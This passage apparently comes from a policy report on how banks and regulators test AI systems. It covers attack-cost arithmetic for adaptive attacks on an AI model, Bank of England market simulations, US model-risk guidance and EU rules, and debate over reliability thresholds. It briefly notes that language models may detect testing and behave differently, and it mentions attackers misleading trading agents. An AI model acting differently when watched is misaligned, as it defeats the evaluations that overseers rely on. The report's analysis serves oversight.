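The study tested each defence on its own, whereas a bank would normally combine several. It also gave attackers plenty of computing power, because it was designed to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. The cost matters to a bank, though. If each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability q, an attacker spends c/q on average for each success. At $2 per attempt and a success rate of 0.41%, that is about $490, so an attacker would make almost nothing by stealing $500 but a large profit by stealing $50,000.

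The later figure of 0.41% for Mythos 5 is more encouraging because those attacks adapted to the model, but some other companies' models did far worse. The rate also depends on the attackers and their budget, so a better-funded group could succeed more often.

A payment limit outside the model is easier to check because testers can inspect its code, but they still have to make sure the agent has no other way to send money.

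### Simulated markets and the Bank of England's tests

No historical record shows what would happen if thousands of AI agents traded on the same news, so researchers have to simulate it. The results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how traders behave. In the earlier simulation of a false headline, for example, varying the timing of 400 agents' decisions prevented most of the crashes. A simulation is more convincing if its result holds under reasonable changes to those assumptions. Language models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently from how they would in a real market.

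In April 2026, the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that it was using scenario analysis and simulations to study AI. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, reports that the work would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off. The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank denied. Earlier that month, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had said that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the danger could grow quickly.

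The Bank of England said in July that it is adding AI scenarios to its tests of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and other disruption, and that it expects to put more weight on failures that hit many firms at once. It is also working with the London centre of the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub on Project Logos, which puts agents based on language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market so that central banks can observe how the agents behave. The Bank's July account describes the project's aims but no findings.

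Project Logos could show whether agents with similar models sell at the same time, and what makes this more likely. It could not show how similar the agents at real firms are, because that depends on designs that firms have good reason to keep private. The Bank of England asks whether regulators have the information and powers to contain such collective behaviour. It also expects that firms may rely on AI more directly for trading if AI starts to beat older models in tests. Testing one firm at a time would miss the danger that all of them adopt similar systems.

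### What American supervisors ask for

In April 2026, three American bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), describes testing models on data kept out of training and on data from later periods, comparing predictions with outcomes, and monitoring performance as customers and markets change. The guidance sets no minimum accuracy, but a bank may need to adjust or rebuild a model if errors persist beyond the bank's own limits.

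Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the new guidance sets no schedule for reviewing models, whereas the old guidance told banks to review each one at least once a year. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

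SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a conventional model that scores a mortgage applicant but not an agent that reads the applicant's payslips, even if the score depends on what the agent finds. Banks themselves are supposed to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems.

The regulators promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned, and the regulators do not appear to have issued it since.

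The OCC (2026) published a framework in November to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, so a simple program that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. But the framework creates no enforceable standards, so a bank that measured only average performance would break no rule in it.

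State regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own guide. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the regulators' umbrella group published questions for examiners to ask, documents to request and levels of risk. Examiners are already asking some of these questions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that federal regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

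### Rules in Britain and the European Union

Since May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks to follow five principles for managing models if they use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The principles cover AI models and include independent validation, but each bank chooses the tests and decides what results are acceptable.

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Developers have to test high-risk systems before use against measures and thresholds that the developers themselves choose in advance, and make the systems suitably resistant to errors and attacks. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

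Trading models come under older rules. EU firms that trade by algorithm have to test their systems before using them and run a yearly stress test at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. The stress test sets a fixed and demanding standard, but it only measures whether the system can handle the traffic, so an algorithm that makes terrible trades could still pass.

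The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires the most important financial firms to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. The testers look for ways to break in or disrupt services, but people can usually game credit models or mislead trading agents without doing either. A firm might also replace an AI system's underlying model several times between tests.

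### Arguments over fixed thresholds

Regulators could instead require every system to reach a set level of reliability before a firm may use it. This would stop a firm from deciding after a disappointing test that the result was good enough. It would also protect careful firms from losing business to rivals that test less. Examiners would have a firmer basis for refusing permission because they could cite a number rather than argue about principles.

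The success threshold is hard to choose because it depends on the agent's task. The invoice agent in the earlier example breaks even at 99.75% success, but an agent that only drafts letters for staff to check could be useful at 80%. A single threshold would be too lax for payments or needlessly strict for letters.

Thresholds are also hard to test fairly. If a firm has to complete 3/p trials without a failure to show that a system's failure rate is below a limit p, a system whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit fails the test about a quarter of the time. Allowing for a few failures requires a longer test. A firm might also pick easy test cases, or keep retesting until a system passes by luck.

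A system that meets a threshold in calm conditions may fall below it in a recession. The threshold can also be hard to enforce then, as regulators found in 2020 when they suspended the penalties in the Basel test. Against an adaptive attacker, there may be no stable success rate to compare with a threshold.

These problems partly explain why American regulators chose principles. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that regulators think AI is advancing too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks still have to deal with the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely. Those tools are less useful if examiners can't act on what they find. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits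 Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

A limit on losses would suit finance better than a limit on errors. Suppose a bank lets its payment agent lose at most $1,000 a month on average, and the agent makes 10,000 payments a month. If each mistake costs $2,000, the agent can make a mistake on at most one payment in 20,000. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 60,000 trials without a mistake. If software caps each payment at $500, the agent can make mistakes four times as often, and about 15,000 such trials are enough. The bank can therefore meet the standard with a better agent, a tighter cap or both, and a regulator can check the cap without running the agent.

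Someone also has to decide what happens when a system fails a test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared two AI developers' proposals for testing the most advanced models. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed, as aviation regulators can with aircraft. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release. Both proposals concern the developers of general models, not the banks that use them, so a model could pass either test and still be unsafe in a bank that let it make unlimited payments.
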